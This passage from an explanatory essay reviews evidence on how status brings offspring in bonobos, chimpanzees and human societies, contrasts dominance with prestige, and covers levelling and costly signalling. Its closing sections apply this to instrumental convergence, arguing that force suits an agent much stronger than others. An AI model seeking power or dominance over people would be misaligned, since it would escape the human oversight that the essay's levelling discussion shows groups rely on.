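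It is also unclear how much high rank increases the number of offspring a female bonobo has. The best evidence of a benefit concerns her sons. *Males with a mother living in their group have higher paternity success* (Surbeck, Boesch and colleagues, 2019) compared 39 bonobo paternities with 263 chimpanzee paternities. A male bonobo was about three times as likely to father an infant if his mother lived in the group, but male chimpanzees gained no such advantage. Bonobo mothers bring their sons close to fertile females, stop other males from interrupting their sons' mating, interrupt rivals' mating, and help their sons gain rank.

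A son could also do well merely because he inherited his mother's good health, but then the same link should appear in chimpanzees. In one bonobo group at Wamba, the top-ranking female had three adult sons in the group, who ranked first, second and fourth among the males (Toda and Furuichi, 2026, *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank-Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*).

### Inequality and aggression among bonobo males

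Surbeck, Langergraber and colleagues (2017), in *Male reproductive skew is higher in bonobos than chimpanzees*, found that male bonobos had greater reproductive skew, meaning they shared paternity less evenly, and a stronger link between rank and paternity. Researchers had expected bonobos to share paternity more evenly than chimpanzees, because male bonobos have less power over females and female bonobos appear fertile for longer periods. The result came from a single bonobo group (Caputo 2017, press release), but later work at other sites pointed the same way. Ishizuka, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba*, found that the alphas of two groups had fathered at least 9 of 17 offspring. A comparison that Toda and Furuichi cite put the most successful male's average share of paternity at 69% in bonobos and 44% in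 chimpanzees.

The share of offspring that alpha chimpanzees father varies widely, partly because an alpha can exclude a few rivals more easily than many. In *Atypically High Reproductive Skew in a Small Wild Chimpanzee Community*, McCarthy, Lester and colleagues (2020) studied a community of about 20 chimpanzees at Bulindi in Uganda, where the alpha fathered 7 of the 8 offspring they sampled. That share is as high as any reported for bonobos, and they concluded that it may be too early to say that the species differ in this respect.

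| Site | Species | Sample | Fathered by alpha males | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gombe, 1984–2005 | Chimpanzee | 33 pregnancies | 30% | Wroblewski and colleagues |
| Gombe, up to 2014 | Chimpanzee | 56 conceptions | 20% | Feldblum and colleagues |
| Bulindi | Chimpanzee | 8 offspring | 88% | McCarthy and colleagues |
| Wamba | Bonobo | 17 offspring | at least 53% | Ishizuka and colleagues |

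Small samples also exaggerate the share of the most successful male. If five males had equal chances and fathered ten infants between them, the luckiest would father nearly four on average, although an equal share is two. More careful measures of skew correct for this, but a simple comparison of top shares will tend to make bonobos look more unequal than chimpanzees because fewer bonobo paternities are known. The exact size of the gap is therefore unreliable, and the safer conclusion is that rank matters at least as much to male bonobos as to male chimpanzees.

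Male bonobos are also less peaceful than their reputation suggests. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. Aggressive acts involving these males were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos as among the chimpanzees, and acts with physical contact were 3.0 times as frequent. In both species, males who used more physical aggression mated more often with females who showed signs of fertility. The two most physically aggressive bonobos had fathered 80% of the offspring attributed to the males in the study.

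The male chimpanzees used coalitions in 13.2% of the aggressive acts they started, and the male bonobos in only 1.0%. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that this difference makes fights more dangerous for chimpanzees, who therefore fight less often. A chimpanzee who starts a fight may face several opponents, and he may also lose an ally he needs against neighbouring groups. In the Hawk–Dove game, doubling the harm done by an injury from 10 to 20 would likewise halve the share of Hawks, from 40% to 20%. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and did not measure the harm done by fighting.

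The difference in frequency may not hold for the species as a whole. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species, though groups of the same species varied widely. It also cites a field comparison of two other communities, in which male chimpanzees used more physical aggression than male bonobos. In both the zoo groups and the Kokolopori–Gombe comparison, female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. The species differ much more clearly in killing than in everyday aggression. The anthropologist Brian Hare, who argues that selection made male bonobos less aggressive, told The New York Times (2024) that chimpanzees murder and bonobos don't.

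### Why the two species differ

A common explanation for the difference between the two species is food supply. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where food is thought to be more plentiful and steadier through the year, and where no gorillas compete for it. Females who can find enough food in one place can stay together, which lets them form coalitions and choose their mates. Chimpanzee females often have to spread out to feed, so a male is more likely to find one without allies. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* sets out this argument.

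*Attractiveness of female sexual signaling predicts differences in female grouping patterns* disputes the first step. It found that food had little influence on how much bonobo females associated, and that the attractiveness of females with sexual swellings better explained the difference between the species. But it measured food indirectly, by the time the apes spent feeding, and could not compare the total supply in the two habitats.

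Female grouping might also explain why bonobo paternity is so unequal. If the females stay together, a dominant male can watch them all, and a subordinate can seldom lead one away. Toda and Furuichi found that males of every rank at Wamba mated about equally often, but high-ranking males had a disproportionate share of the matings with females who were likely to conceive. Females may also prefer high-ranking males. A chimpanzee alpha may also have to tolerate some matings by his male supporters, whereas a bonobo whose main ally is his mother would not.

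Chimpanzees and bonobos differ in food, female grouping, sexual signals and relations between groups, so comparing only these two species can't separate the causes. The comparison does show that high rank can bring males more offspring in quite different societies, whether they reach it through male allies or with their mothers' help. That supports the usefulness claim, though only for animals who compete for mates within a group. The comparison gives no direct evidence about what our own ancestors were like. Michael Wilson, one of Mouginot's co-authors, says in the University of Minnesota's *Belligerent bonobos* that the ancestor we share with both apes was "probably really different from bonobos or chimpanzees or humans". Finding out whether rank brought people more children requires evidence from human societies.

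## Does high status bring more children in human societies?

The broadest evidence comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), a meta-analysis that pools 288 associations between men's status and their reproduction from 46 earlier studies. It excludes industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine affect family size there.

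Some of the studies measured status fairly directly, as political influence. Others measured physical size or strength, hunting skill, or wealth, which tend to bring status. The measures of reproduction included surviving children, births, child deaths, the number of wives or affairs, and qualities of a man's wife, such as her youth or how much food she produced.

The link between men's status and reproduction was real but weak. The overall effect was 0.19, and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.09 to 0.31. The figure can be read as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one, so status accounts for less than 4% of the differences between men in reproduction. On average, a man one standard deviation above the mean in status was 0.19 standard deviations above it in reproduction. If men in some society had six surviving children on average, with a standard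 deviation of three, such a man would average about half a child more. If status and family size both follow a bell curve, the higher-status man in a randomly chosen pair would have the larger family about 56% of the time.

### Foragers and farmers

People lived by foraging for most of human history, and many of the foragers anthropologists have studied are fairly egalitarian. The men typically decide things by consensus, and leaders gain little. If our ancestors lived like this, high status may have brought few extra children until farming let some families accumulate land and herds. Von Rueden and Jaeggi call this the egalitarianism hypothesis. If it is right, selection for status-seeking was weak until about 10,000 years ago.

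They compared four ways of life:

| Way of life | Associations | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Gardening with simple tools | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Farming with ploughs and draught animals | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Herding | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

The figures for foragers and farmers are the same, which counts against the hypothesis. But the intervals are wide, and a comparison of this size could easily fail to detect a difference even if the true effect were twice as large among farmers as among foragers.

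One reason farming may not have strengthened the link is that societies with the same way of life differ so much. The Yanomamö and Waorani both garden and have similar politics, but Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, while Waorani warriors did not. Another possible reason is that where children need inherited land or wealth to do well, better-off parents may choose to have fewer children. The men at the top may not face this trade-off, so a few rulers could father huge families without changing the average link much.

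Huang, Arlet and colleagues found a similar result in other primates. In *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, they report that rank brought no greater benefits in groups with steeper hierarchies. So a society can look quite equal while its higher-ranking members still do somewhat better.

The meta-analysis also found almost identical effects for strength, hunting skill, wealth and influence, but this is partly because of its method. Von Rueden and Jaeggi averaged over many statistical models and counted a factor's effect as zero in any model that left it out. The models that fitted best left out the kind of status. Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, reanalysed the data on strength and hunting skill separately. For surviving children, they estimated an effect of 0.18 for physical size and strength and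 0.30 for hunting skill. The estimates are too uncertain to show that hunting skill matters more, but they also give little reason to think that the two matter equally.

A larger analysis, *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* (Lidborg, Cross and colleagues, 2022), pooled 96 studies of masculine traits, including many from industrial societies. Strength and muscularity were the only traits that consistently predicted both mating and reproduction. This supports the finding on strength, though strong men might have more children for reasons unrelated to status. Height predicted mating but not reproduction, and no trait had a clear effect on whether children survived.

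### Marriage and the measure of reproduction

Differences in marriage customs and in the measure of reproduction explained much more than differences in how people got their food. The next table separates polygynous societies, where some men have several wives, from monogamous ones. Positive numbers always mean that higher status went with better reproduction.

| Measure | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
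|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fewer child deaths | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The link between a man's status and his number of surviving children is about a third weaker in monogamous societies than in polygynous ones, but the link with births is the same in both. A high-status man in a monogamous society cannot take a second wife, which could explain the weaker link for surviving children, but then the link with births should be weaker too. He does tend to marry a woman who is better nourished, produces more food or has children at shorter intervals. The estimates for different measures don't all come from the same studies, so the size of the marriage effect is uncertain.

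Status was associated much more strongly with mating and births than with child survival. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that men's status-seeking evolved more as a way to get mates than to care for children. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that fathers can do little to prevent many child deaths.

Men can have several wives without being rich. Among the BaYaka, a foraging people in Central Africa, *Polygyny without wealth* found that men whom others favoured in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives, and that men with several wives had more living children for their age. However, Chen Zeng and colleagues cite research on the Chabu of Ethiopia in which men whom others feared had more wives but not necessarily more surviving children.

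### Why the link looks stronger in other primates

Von Rueden and Jaeggi ran the same kind of analysis on 53 associations between rank and mating success in male nonhuman primates and found an effect of 0.80. They present this as an ordinary correlation in their abstract, but their results section gives it on the Fisher's Z scale, where 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. (The human figure of 0.19 is practically the same on both scales.) With a correlation of 0.66, the higher-ranking of two males would have greater mating success about 73% of the time.

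The human figure combines five kinds of outcome and the primate figure covers only mating, but the gap remains when only mating success is compared, since the human estimates for it are just 0.20 and 0.13. The comparison may still exaggerate the gap. Height and cattle are rough indicators of a man's status, which makes correlations look weaker, whereas primatologists usually work out rank from who gives way to whom. Matings also don't translate directly into offspring, and rank changes over a lifetime, so a male who mates often while he is high-ranking may not have the most offspring in the end.

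But some of the gap is probably real. People depend on one another for food, so a man has a lot to lose by antagonising his neighbours. Group members also act together to restrain or punish anyone who tries to dominate them, a practice called levelling. Women's choice of partners may also limit what high-ranking men can gain. If these explanations are right, the features of human life that make allies valuable also reduce the benefit of high status.

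### How status leads to children among the Tsimane

In *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011) tried to go beyond correlation and trace how status might lead to more children among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane grow plantains, rice, manioc and corn, hunt and fish, and live in villages of 50 to 500 people (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017, *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*). Most marriages are monogamous, and women have about nine children on average.

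In this research, a man counted as dominant if he was likely to win a one-on-one fight, and as prestigious if he had influence across the community. Both kinds of men had more children within marriage for their age, and also had more affairs. Allies supported them and competitors deferred to them. But only the prestigious men's children were less likely to die, and only the prestigious men's wives tended to have their first child young. Wives' early first births appeared to be the strongest path from status to reproduction in this population.

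UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility* reports that prestigious men married earlier and could rely on more allies and cooperative partners. Support in conflicts and help with producing food were among the best predictors of how many surviving children a man had. High-status men did not receive more food from others than their peers did, so tribute does not explain why they had more children.

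Allies and cooperative partners would help with almost any goal, but marrying a young wife helps mainly with having children. This second path is the strongest in this research, and it gives little reason to expect other kinds of agents to want status, so it offers little support for the instrumental convergence thesis.

The samples in this work are small and come from a single people. *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition* notes that the group's first status rankings covered 57 men in one community with relatively close ties to the market. The evidence is weaker for the separate paths than for the general link between status and children.

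### What women gain from status

Both the meta-analysis and the 2011 Tsimane study cover only men. Von Rueden said he had difficulty interviewing Tsimane women because they tend to be shy around unrelated men. Alami, von Rueden and colleagues later studied women in one Tsimane village (*Mother's social status is associated with child health in a horticulturalist population*, 2020). They asked villagers to rank photographs of their neighbours by influence in community debates, ability to manage community projects, and how much respect they received. Doctors examined 142 children of 47 mothers over several years.

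Women with more influence in debates had healthier children. A woman at the 75th percentile of influence had children who were about 0.4 standard deviations taller and heavier for their age than those of a woman at the 25th percentile. The model also predicted that doctors would find a common illness in 40% of the more influential woman's children and 64% of the less influential woman's. A father's influence had no clear link with his children's health after adjusting for the mother's influence. Unlike the men in the earlier study, women with higher status did not have more births for their age.

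Alami and colleagues suggest that influential women can direct resources towards their children. At one meeting about a new well, a highly influential woman insisted on joining the committee and helped decide where to put the well. But children's illnesses could also reduce their mothers' influence, if mothers of sick children miss meetings. The researchers found no connection between children's illnesses and mothers' attendance, though they had attendance records for only two meetings.

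Respect and project leadership did not predict children's health once the analysis included influence. Having a say in meetings may be what matters, or the result for influence may be partly due to chance. The study did not measure child deaths directly.

The pattern is similar in other primates. *Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates* (2012) found that dominant females' infants were more likely to survive their first year, but found no effect of dominance on the number of infants females had after accounting for how closely the species were related. High status may therefore have given women more surviving children without more births, but the human evidence for this is thin.

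### From present correlations to past selection

The usefulness claim holds only if status caused people to have more children, but the correlations could have arisen in other ways. A man may gain status from having many children, since grown sons and sons-in-law make good allies. Fatherhood can also change how hard a man works. Among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, men with a newborn in camp bring in more of the foods that are shared less widely.

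A third factor could also cause both high status and more children. *Hunting, Social Status and Biological Fitness*, by Gurven and von Rueden, reports that researchers have linked status from hunting to higher fitness almost everywhere they have looked. But a healthy man may both hunt better and father more children. Von Rueden also pointed out that some people start with a larger body, more relatives or a more persuasive personality. If good health explained the whole correlation, a man with a stronger desire for status would not have more children by pursuing it. Age is a less serious worry, because the overall result barely changed when the meta-analysis took account of whether each study had adjusted for age. Studies that measured men's status before they had children would be much better evidence.

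It is also unclear how well the 33 societies represent our ancestors, because they are the ones where an anthropologist happened to measure both status and reproduction. If modern foragers have been pushed onto poor land and become more equal as a result, the link may have been stronger in the past. Some of the monogamy in the sample came from contact with Christianity, which may also have weakened the link. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. When they could learn only that a result was not significant, they counted it as zero, which probably made their estimate a little low.

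If higher status causes men to have more children, even a weak effect could have mattered. In the society described earlier, where men average six surviving children with a standard deviation of three, an effect of 0.19 means that a man one standard deviation above average in status has 9.5% more children than average. If the desire for status has a correlation of 0.3 with actual status, and affects family size only through status, men one standard deviation above average in this desire have about 2.9% more children. If genes account for 30% of the variation in the desire, men and women inherit it equally, and it brings women no extra children, the average desire rises by about 0.004 standard deviations per generation, or almost 0.9 over 200 generations. The numbers for the desire are invented, and the result also assumes that the link between status and family size stays the same for thousands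 of years.

Natural selection could have favoured status-seeking without the same families keeping high status over generations. Von Rueden and Jaeggi warn that high-status lineages may not have kept having more children, because sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes and new mutations accumulate. They suggest that people may share an evolved tendency to adjust their behaviour to their own traits, such as strength or intelligence. For example, everyone might inherit a tendency to compete harder if they are strong, while strength varies from one generation to the next.

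In that case, men today could differ in status mainly because they differ in strength, skill or luck, even if they all want it about equally. The correlation with family size would show that having status helps men have more children, which is what the usefulness claim requires, but not that wanting status more does. The motive claim requires separate evidence about what people want and why.

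## How do dominance and prestige differ as routes to status?

People may defer to someone because they fear or admire him. Contest models explain deference based on fear, since an animal gives way to avoid a fight it would probably lose. They don't explain why people defer to a good hunter or healer who has never threatened anyone.

### Deference as payment for learning

Henrich and Gil-White proposed an explanation in *The evolution of prestige*, which they call an "information goods" theory. It has four steps:

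1. People learn much of what they need from others, so natural selection favoured learners who could judge possible models and copy the most successful.
2. Copying works better at close range. Someone who spends a season with a skilled bowmaker sees which wood she rejects and how she corrects her mistakes.
3. A good model has limited time, so learners compete for access to her. They pay with deference, such as praise, favours and a readiness to give way. Those who were inclined to ingratiate themselves learned more.
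4. Once many people behave like this, a newcomer can see who receives the most deference and start by copying that person, without having to judge anyone's skill.

The skilled person benefits too, so selection could also have favoured wanting this kind of deference. Unlike in the Hawk–Dove game, where whatever one animal wins the other goes without, neither side has to lose by the exchange, because a bowmaker who teaches her craft still has it.

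Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) distinguish three ways of choosing whom to copy. A learner can judge skill directly, but this can take a lot of careful watching, and beginners may do it badly. She can look for signs of success, such as wealth or, in some societies, bigger yams. Or she can look at whom other learners pay attention to, as in step 4.

ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026) describes an experiment on this last method by the anthropologist Thomas Morgan and his colleagues. They put 800 volunteers in small groups and asked which colour was most common among a set of dots. After guessing, each volunteer had to copy another member's answer. Volunteers could see how often each member had been right and how often others had copied that member. They favoured members who had often been right and those whom others had often copied, sometimes favouring the second more strongly.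 Within minutes, one or two people were shaping most of the decisions in many groups.

This is good evidence for step 4. It doesn't test step 3, because the volunteers had to copy someone and gave up nothing to do so. It also suggests that prestige can grow out of proportion to the skill that first earned it, since a few early followers attract more.

### How fear and respect differ in behaviour

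If the theory is right, dominance and prestige should produce different feelings and behaviour. The table combines the theory's predictions with findings that Chen Zeng and colleagues review.

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| What followers feel | Fear | Respect and admiration |
| What followers do | Keep their distance | Seek the person out |
| Why followers watch | To anticipate an attack | To learn |
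| Why followers go along | To avoid harm | Because they are persuaded or want to please |
| How the high-status person talks | Takes over the conversation, exaggerates own contribution | Praises others, invites criticism |
| Posture | Expansive, head tilted down | Upright, head tilted up, smiling |
| Voice | Lower | Higher |
| Kind of pride | Arrogance | Satisfaction in real achievement |

Followers may avoid looking a dominant person in the eye because a direct stare can seem like a challenge. The findings on pride come from Western, industrialised societies, so they may not hold elsewhere.

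### Both routes in the same group

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether both routes can work in one group. They assigned 191 students to 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and a high score would earn each member $5. Afterwards the members rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her."

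The researchers measured influence in three ways. Group members rated it, and so did two outsiders who watched videos of the discussions. The third measure compared each student's private ranking of 15 items with the group's final ranking. The researchers added up the differences in each item's position, and a smaller total counted as more influence. The table gives the correlations between these measures and members' ratings of dominance and prestige.

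| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as members rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outsiders rated it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige both predicted influence on all three measures, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Members liked the prestigious students but were roughly neutral about the dominant ones.

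The effect on the group's decision was small. The average student's ranking differed from the group's by a total of about 38 places. One extra point of dominance, on a seven-point scale, reduced this difference by about 3.9 places, and one extra point of prestige reduced it by about 4.1. Even these figures may overstate the influence, since a student with ordinary opinions would end up close to the group's ranking without persuading anyone.

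In a second experiment, 59 other students wore an eye tracker while watching two minutes of clips from these discussions, with three group members in view. They looked at a person about 1.6 seconds longer for each extra point of dominance and 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige. These figures adjust for where the person sat and how much they spoke.

The weak point of this research is that it involved little fear. The average dominance rating was 2.3 out of 7, and outsiders rated dominance by how "bossy and pushy" someone seemed. Strangers discussing moon equipment for 20 minutes can't do each other much harm, and they have little reason to organise against a bully they will never see again. The experiment shows that pushy people can get their way for a short time, but not that intimidation works among people who live together.

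### How foragers restrain would-be leaders

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that intimidation often fails among mobile hunter-gatherers. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) and earlier work, he described levelling, in which the weaker members of a group jointly dominate the strong, and called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy. According to Chen Zeng and colleagues, the sanctions begin with criticism and ridicule and can escalate to ostracism or execution. People also watch for early signs of trouble, such as someone giving orders or being selfish when sharing food.

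The contest models help explain why this can work. In the Hawk–Dove example, fighting was worthwhile only if the chance of winning was above 71%. If each member of a band has a 30% chance of beating a bully, nobody should challenge him alone. But five people who attack him together may be almost certain to win, and each runs less risk. Language lets them plan the attack in secret, and poisoned arrows let a weak person kill a strong one from a distance. Members can also leave, since marriage and gift exchange give them ties to other bands, and a bully gains little if the people he exploits move away.

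Levelling may not happen, because everyone would prefer someone else to take the risk. In the mathematical models that Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) cite, levelling emerges when participants gain more than they lose, or when the group's social ties make it easy to form a coalition.

Levelling also limits prestige. Hunter-gatherers often remind their most skilled members that they are no better than anyone else. This may have pushed good hunters to be generous and kept them from turning admiration into lasting privilege. In a survey of leadership across cultures, Garfield and colleagues (2020) found that hunter-gatherers tended to lack leaders with coercive authority. That fits Boehm's account, but it could also be because people who own little and move often are hard to control. We can't observe how often our ancestors levelled one another, and recent foragers may not resemble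 them.

### What dominance costs in four Colombian communities

Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues tried to measure levelling directly in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*. They worked with 496 adults in four rural communities in Colombia, which live by different mixtures of fishing, farming and wage labour. Each participant saw photographs of the adults in their own community and played three games:

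- In the giving game, the participant had 20,000 to 30,000 pesos, depending on the community, to keep or share with anyone in the photographs.
- In the taking game, a coin lay on every photograph, and the participant could take it or leave it for that person.
- In the punishment game, the participant had 15,000 pesos to keep or spend. Every 1,000 pesos spent reduced another person's earnings by 4,000.

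Participants made their choices in private and played for real money, with stakes averaging about $45 per person, or two days' pay at the minimum wage. They also marked the people they considered especially prestigious, dominant, frightening or trustworthy, as well as their friends.

Prestige brought clear benefits in all four communities. Participants were more likely to give to, like and trust people they saw as prestigious, and less likely to take from or punish them.

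In three communities, people were somewhat more likely to befriend and give to those they saw as dominant, but in the smallest community they were less likely to. Participants also feared and distrusted dominant people more, were more likely to punish them and, except in the coastal community, were more likely to take from them. Across the three games, people with a reputation for dominance earned less from others' decisions, while those with a reputation for prestige earned more.

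However, participants punished fewer than 1% of the people they could have punished, whereas they took coins from 57%. A single punishment cost its target as much as losing eight of the coins used in most of the communities, so even a few could make a noticeable difference.

Dominant people seem to keep some supporters partly through generosity. In three communities, they were more likely to give to people who saw them as dominant, though the equivalent link for prestige was much stronger. Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominance can last if a small circle of friends and allies benefits from it, even while most of the community resents it. The chimpanzees Yeroen and Nikkie had a similar alliance at Arnhem.

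The games probably understate the benefits of dominance. A participant could punish a frightening neighbour without the neighbour finding out, whereas in ordinary life fear of retaliation might stop the same person from doing anything. The games also left out what dominant people gain by getting their way in disputes. So this is good evidence that people want to bring down those who dominate them and will pay to do so when it is safe. It is less certain that dominance is a losing strategy overall. Redhead and colleagues expect it to work better in communities without courts and other state institutions to penalise it.

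### One route or two?

Chen Zeng and colleagues accept that norms, weapons and the freedom to leave make dominance less effective in humans than in other apes, but they argue that it still matters. Infants as young as 6 to 10 months expect bigger and stronger individuals to get their way. Among the Tsimane, stronger men were more likely to win disputes but did not receive more respect, as we would expect if people can defer out of fear without admiration.

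The evidence on whether the effect of dominance on status lasts is inconsistent. McClanahan and colleagues followed more than 350 business students who worked in small teams for a month. Students whose teammates rated them as dominant at the start gained influence over that time. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, cite other research in which the effect of dominance faded while the effect of prestige persisted. Chen Zeng and colleagues cite a long-term study by Anderson and colleagues in which aggressive behaviour predicted power at work. But that study's main conclusion was that selfish, combative and manipulative people had no advantage in gaining power, perhaps because they also made fewer friends.

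Other researchers think that human status depends on one thing, a person's value to others. The primatologist Bernard Chapais traces status to competence. Drawing on his work, Durkee and colleagues argue that dominance itself usually takes competence, for example at fighting, arguing or manipulating people. The group may value these abilities too, so a formidable fighter might owe his status to his usefulness in war, even if he also frightens his neighbours.

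To test this, Durkee and colleagues used data from 2,751 people in 14 countries, most of them students, who rated how 240 traits, actions and events would affect someone's status. The items included being physically strong, doing charity work and being unreliable. The researchers then asked several hundred Americans what each item implied about a person's ability and willingness to benefit or harm others.

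Items that suggested an ability to harm others tended to raise status, but mostly because they also suggested an ability to help. When the analysis included all four ratings, the two for benefits had standardised effects of 0.28 to 0.60. The ability to harm had a small effect on men's status (0.11) and no clear effect on women's. Willingness to harm had no clear effect on either. Durkee and colleagues concluded that harming others does not reliably raise status unless it also brings benefits.

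Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021), in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, objected that some of the four ratings were so closely correlated that the analysis could not separate their effects. They combined the two ratings for benefits into one measure and the two for harm into another. This is what they found:

| | Effect of benefits | Effect of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Men's status | 0.78 | 0.18 |
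| Women's status | 0.87 | 0.04 |

They concluded that both matter, but in this analysis the effect of harm on women's status is too small to distinguish from zero. That effect was 0.14 when they used only the ratings of ability or only those of willingness. Even for men, the effect of benefits is more than four times that of harm. The extended reply *Status foundations* reports further analyses in which benefits again mattered more. The statistical objection therefore weakens the claim that harm hardly matters, but not the claim that benefits matter more.

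A more serious problem is that Durkee and colleagues describe rank as access to resources such as food, territory and mates, but their survey respondents rated a person's "status and reputation" in the eyes of peers. A man who takes the best land by threatening his neighbours gains a resource but may damage his reputation. According to Chen Zeng and colleagues, some of the survey's translations used a word for prestige. The survey is therefore strong evidence about what earns esteem, but only weak evidence about who gets contested resources.

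The experiments may favour the opposite conclusion. Durkee and colleagues point out that researchers designed the usual rating scales to make dominance and prestige independent of each other. Finding two separate routes with these scales is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Chen Zeng and colleagues count threats to withhold a benefit as dominance, which includes an employer's threat to dismiss someone. Under a theory based on benefits, workers could equally be deferring to the employer because of their wages. The information goods theory avoids this problem in its clearest cases, because a learner who defers to an expert has nothing to fear from her.

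On balance, the evidence suggests that dominance and prestige are separate routes to status, and that prestige is more important in most human groups. A dominant person can get their way through fear, but fear seldom earns goodwill, and it gives other people a reason to resist.

### How prestige can turn into dominance

The same person can use both routes. A prestigious leader attracts followers, who can punish people on the leader's behalf. Similarly, a formal institution may promote someone for skill and then let that person hire, fire or fine others. Some people also combine the two routes deliberately. In research by the psychologist Patricia Hawley, the children who were best at getting what they wanted used both aggression and help.

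Dominance and prestige can be hard to separate. People often both respect and fear shamans, for example, and Garfield and colleagues found that shamans did not clearly fit a model in which leaders rely on either expertise or force.

Prestige can also spread cooperation. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) argue in *The Big Man Mechanism* that prestige-based leadership may provide a foundation for cooperation in many societies. But the cooperation a prestigious leader makes possible can later give that leader coercive power, so someone who wants to control others may have good reason to seek their admiration first.

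### Which route fits instrumental convergence?

Dominance and prestige both bring influence, which is useful for many ends, so an agent could pursue either as an instrumental goal. But they work under different conditions.

A threat can work on almost anyone who has something to lose. The agent making it doesn't need any skill that others value, but it must be able to harm them, and they must be unable to escape or join forces. Dominance therefore fits the instrumental convergence thesis well when one agent is much stronger than the rest. It is often a poor way to get anything among agents of similar strength, which is close to the exception Bostrom allows for agents with equally powerful competitors.

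Prestige depends on other people choosing to grant it and on having something they want. In the information goods theory, it also depends on learners needing time with an expert. Agents that could copy a skill perfectly from a distance would have no reason to defer to experts in exchange for access, so this part of human psychology may not generalise far. The broader strategy of gaining influence by offering something useful does generalise. Omohundro's chess robot could give lessons to pay for its electricity, even if it had no desire for admiration.

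Prestige is also a more limited form of power than money or force. People who follow a healer's advice about illness may ignore her opinions about land, and they can stop deferring to her if she abuses their trust. Her prestige helps her pursue a wide range of goals mainly when she can convert it into allies, wealth or office.

Much of what people seek is the good opinion of others, which counts against Pinker's description of human ambition as an alpha-male psychology. But it does not follow that ambitious agents in general will prefer admiration to force. Prestige works better than dominance in many human groups partly because the group can usually overpower any one member. An agent that the group could not overpower would have less need of its goodwill.

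## Why can generosity be a way to gain rank?

Levelling pushes good hunters to share, but some people give away far more than their neighbours could demand. On Mer, an island in Australia's Torres Strait, men hunt sea turtles for public feasts and keep none of the meat. They gain prestige by doing this. The information goods theory doesn't fully explain why, because many guests will never hunt and so have nothing to learn. Another explanation is that people learn something about the giver from the gift.

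### When a display is informative

Costly signalling theory is about displays that reveal a quality observers can't see directly, such as skill, strength or wealth. Suppose that observers treat anyone who makes the display better, and that this treatment is worth B. The display costs c to someone who has the quality and k to someone who lacks it. It separates the two when

c < B < k.

Suppose the respect a man earns by supplying a turtle is worth 10 to him. A skilled hunter loses 4 per turtle in time, fuel and risk, while an unskilled one would lose 15 because most of his trips would fail. Supplying a turtle leaves the skilled hunter 6 better off but would leave the unskilled one 5 worse off, so only skilled men do it and the guests can infer their skill. If both men lost only 4, both would supply turtles and the guests would learn nothing about their skill. Supplying a turtle can also reveal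 skill when both men would lose the same amount but benefit differently. If each would lose 8, only the skilled man gains when respect is worth 10 to him and 5 to the unskilled man, because the unskilled man might soon disappoint people.

Observers also need a reason to respond. Smith and Bliege Bird (2000), in *Turtle hunting and tombstone opening*, argue that guests learn with little effort who would make a good ally or husband, or a dangerous rival. A guest who then defers to a hunter is acting on this information, not repaying him for the meat. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) showed in a formal model that providing something for the whole group can signal such qualities, even if the people involved never interact again.

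Smith and Bliege Bird think people use gifts to signal qualities such as strength because free food draws a crowd. A man could also show his strength by fighting a neighbour, but few people would see it.

### The turtle hunters of Mer

From November to April, turtles come ashore to nest and anyone can collect them. For the rest of the year, crews of three to six men travel 16 to 20 kilometres to reefs, where they leap from the boat onto swimming turtles. A family holding a funeral feast or unveiling a tombstone asks for the turtles, and the hunters pay for the fuel. Smith and Bliege Bird recorded hunters delivering 54 turtles to feasts, and the hunters claimed no share of them.

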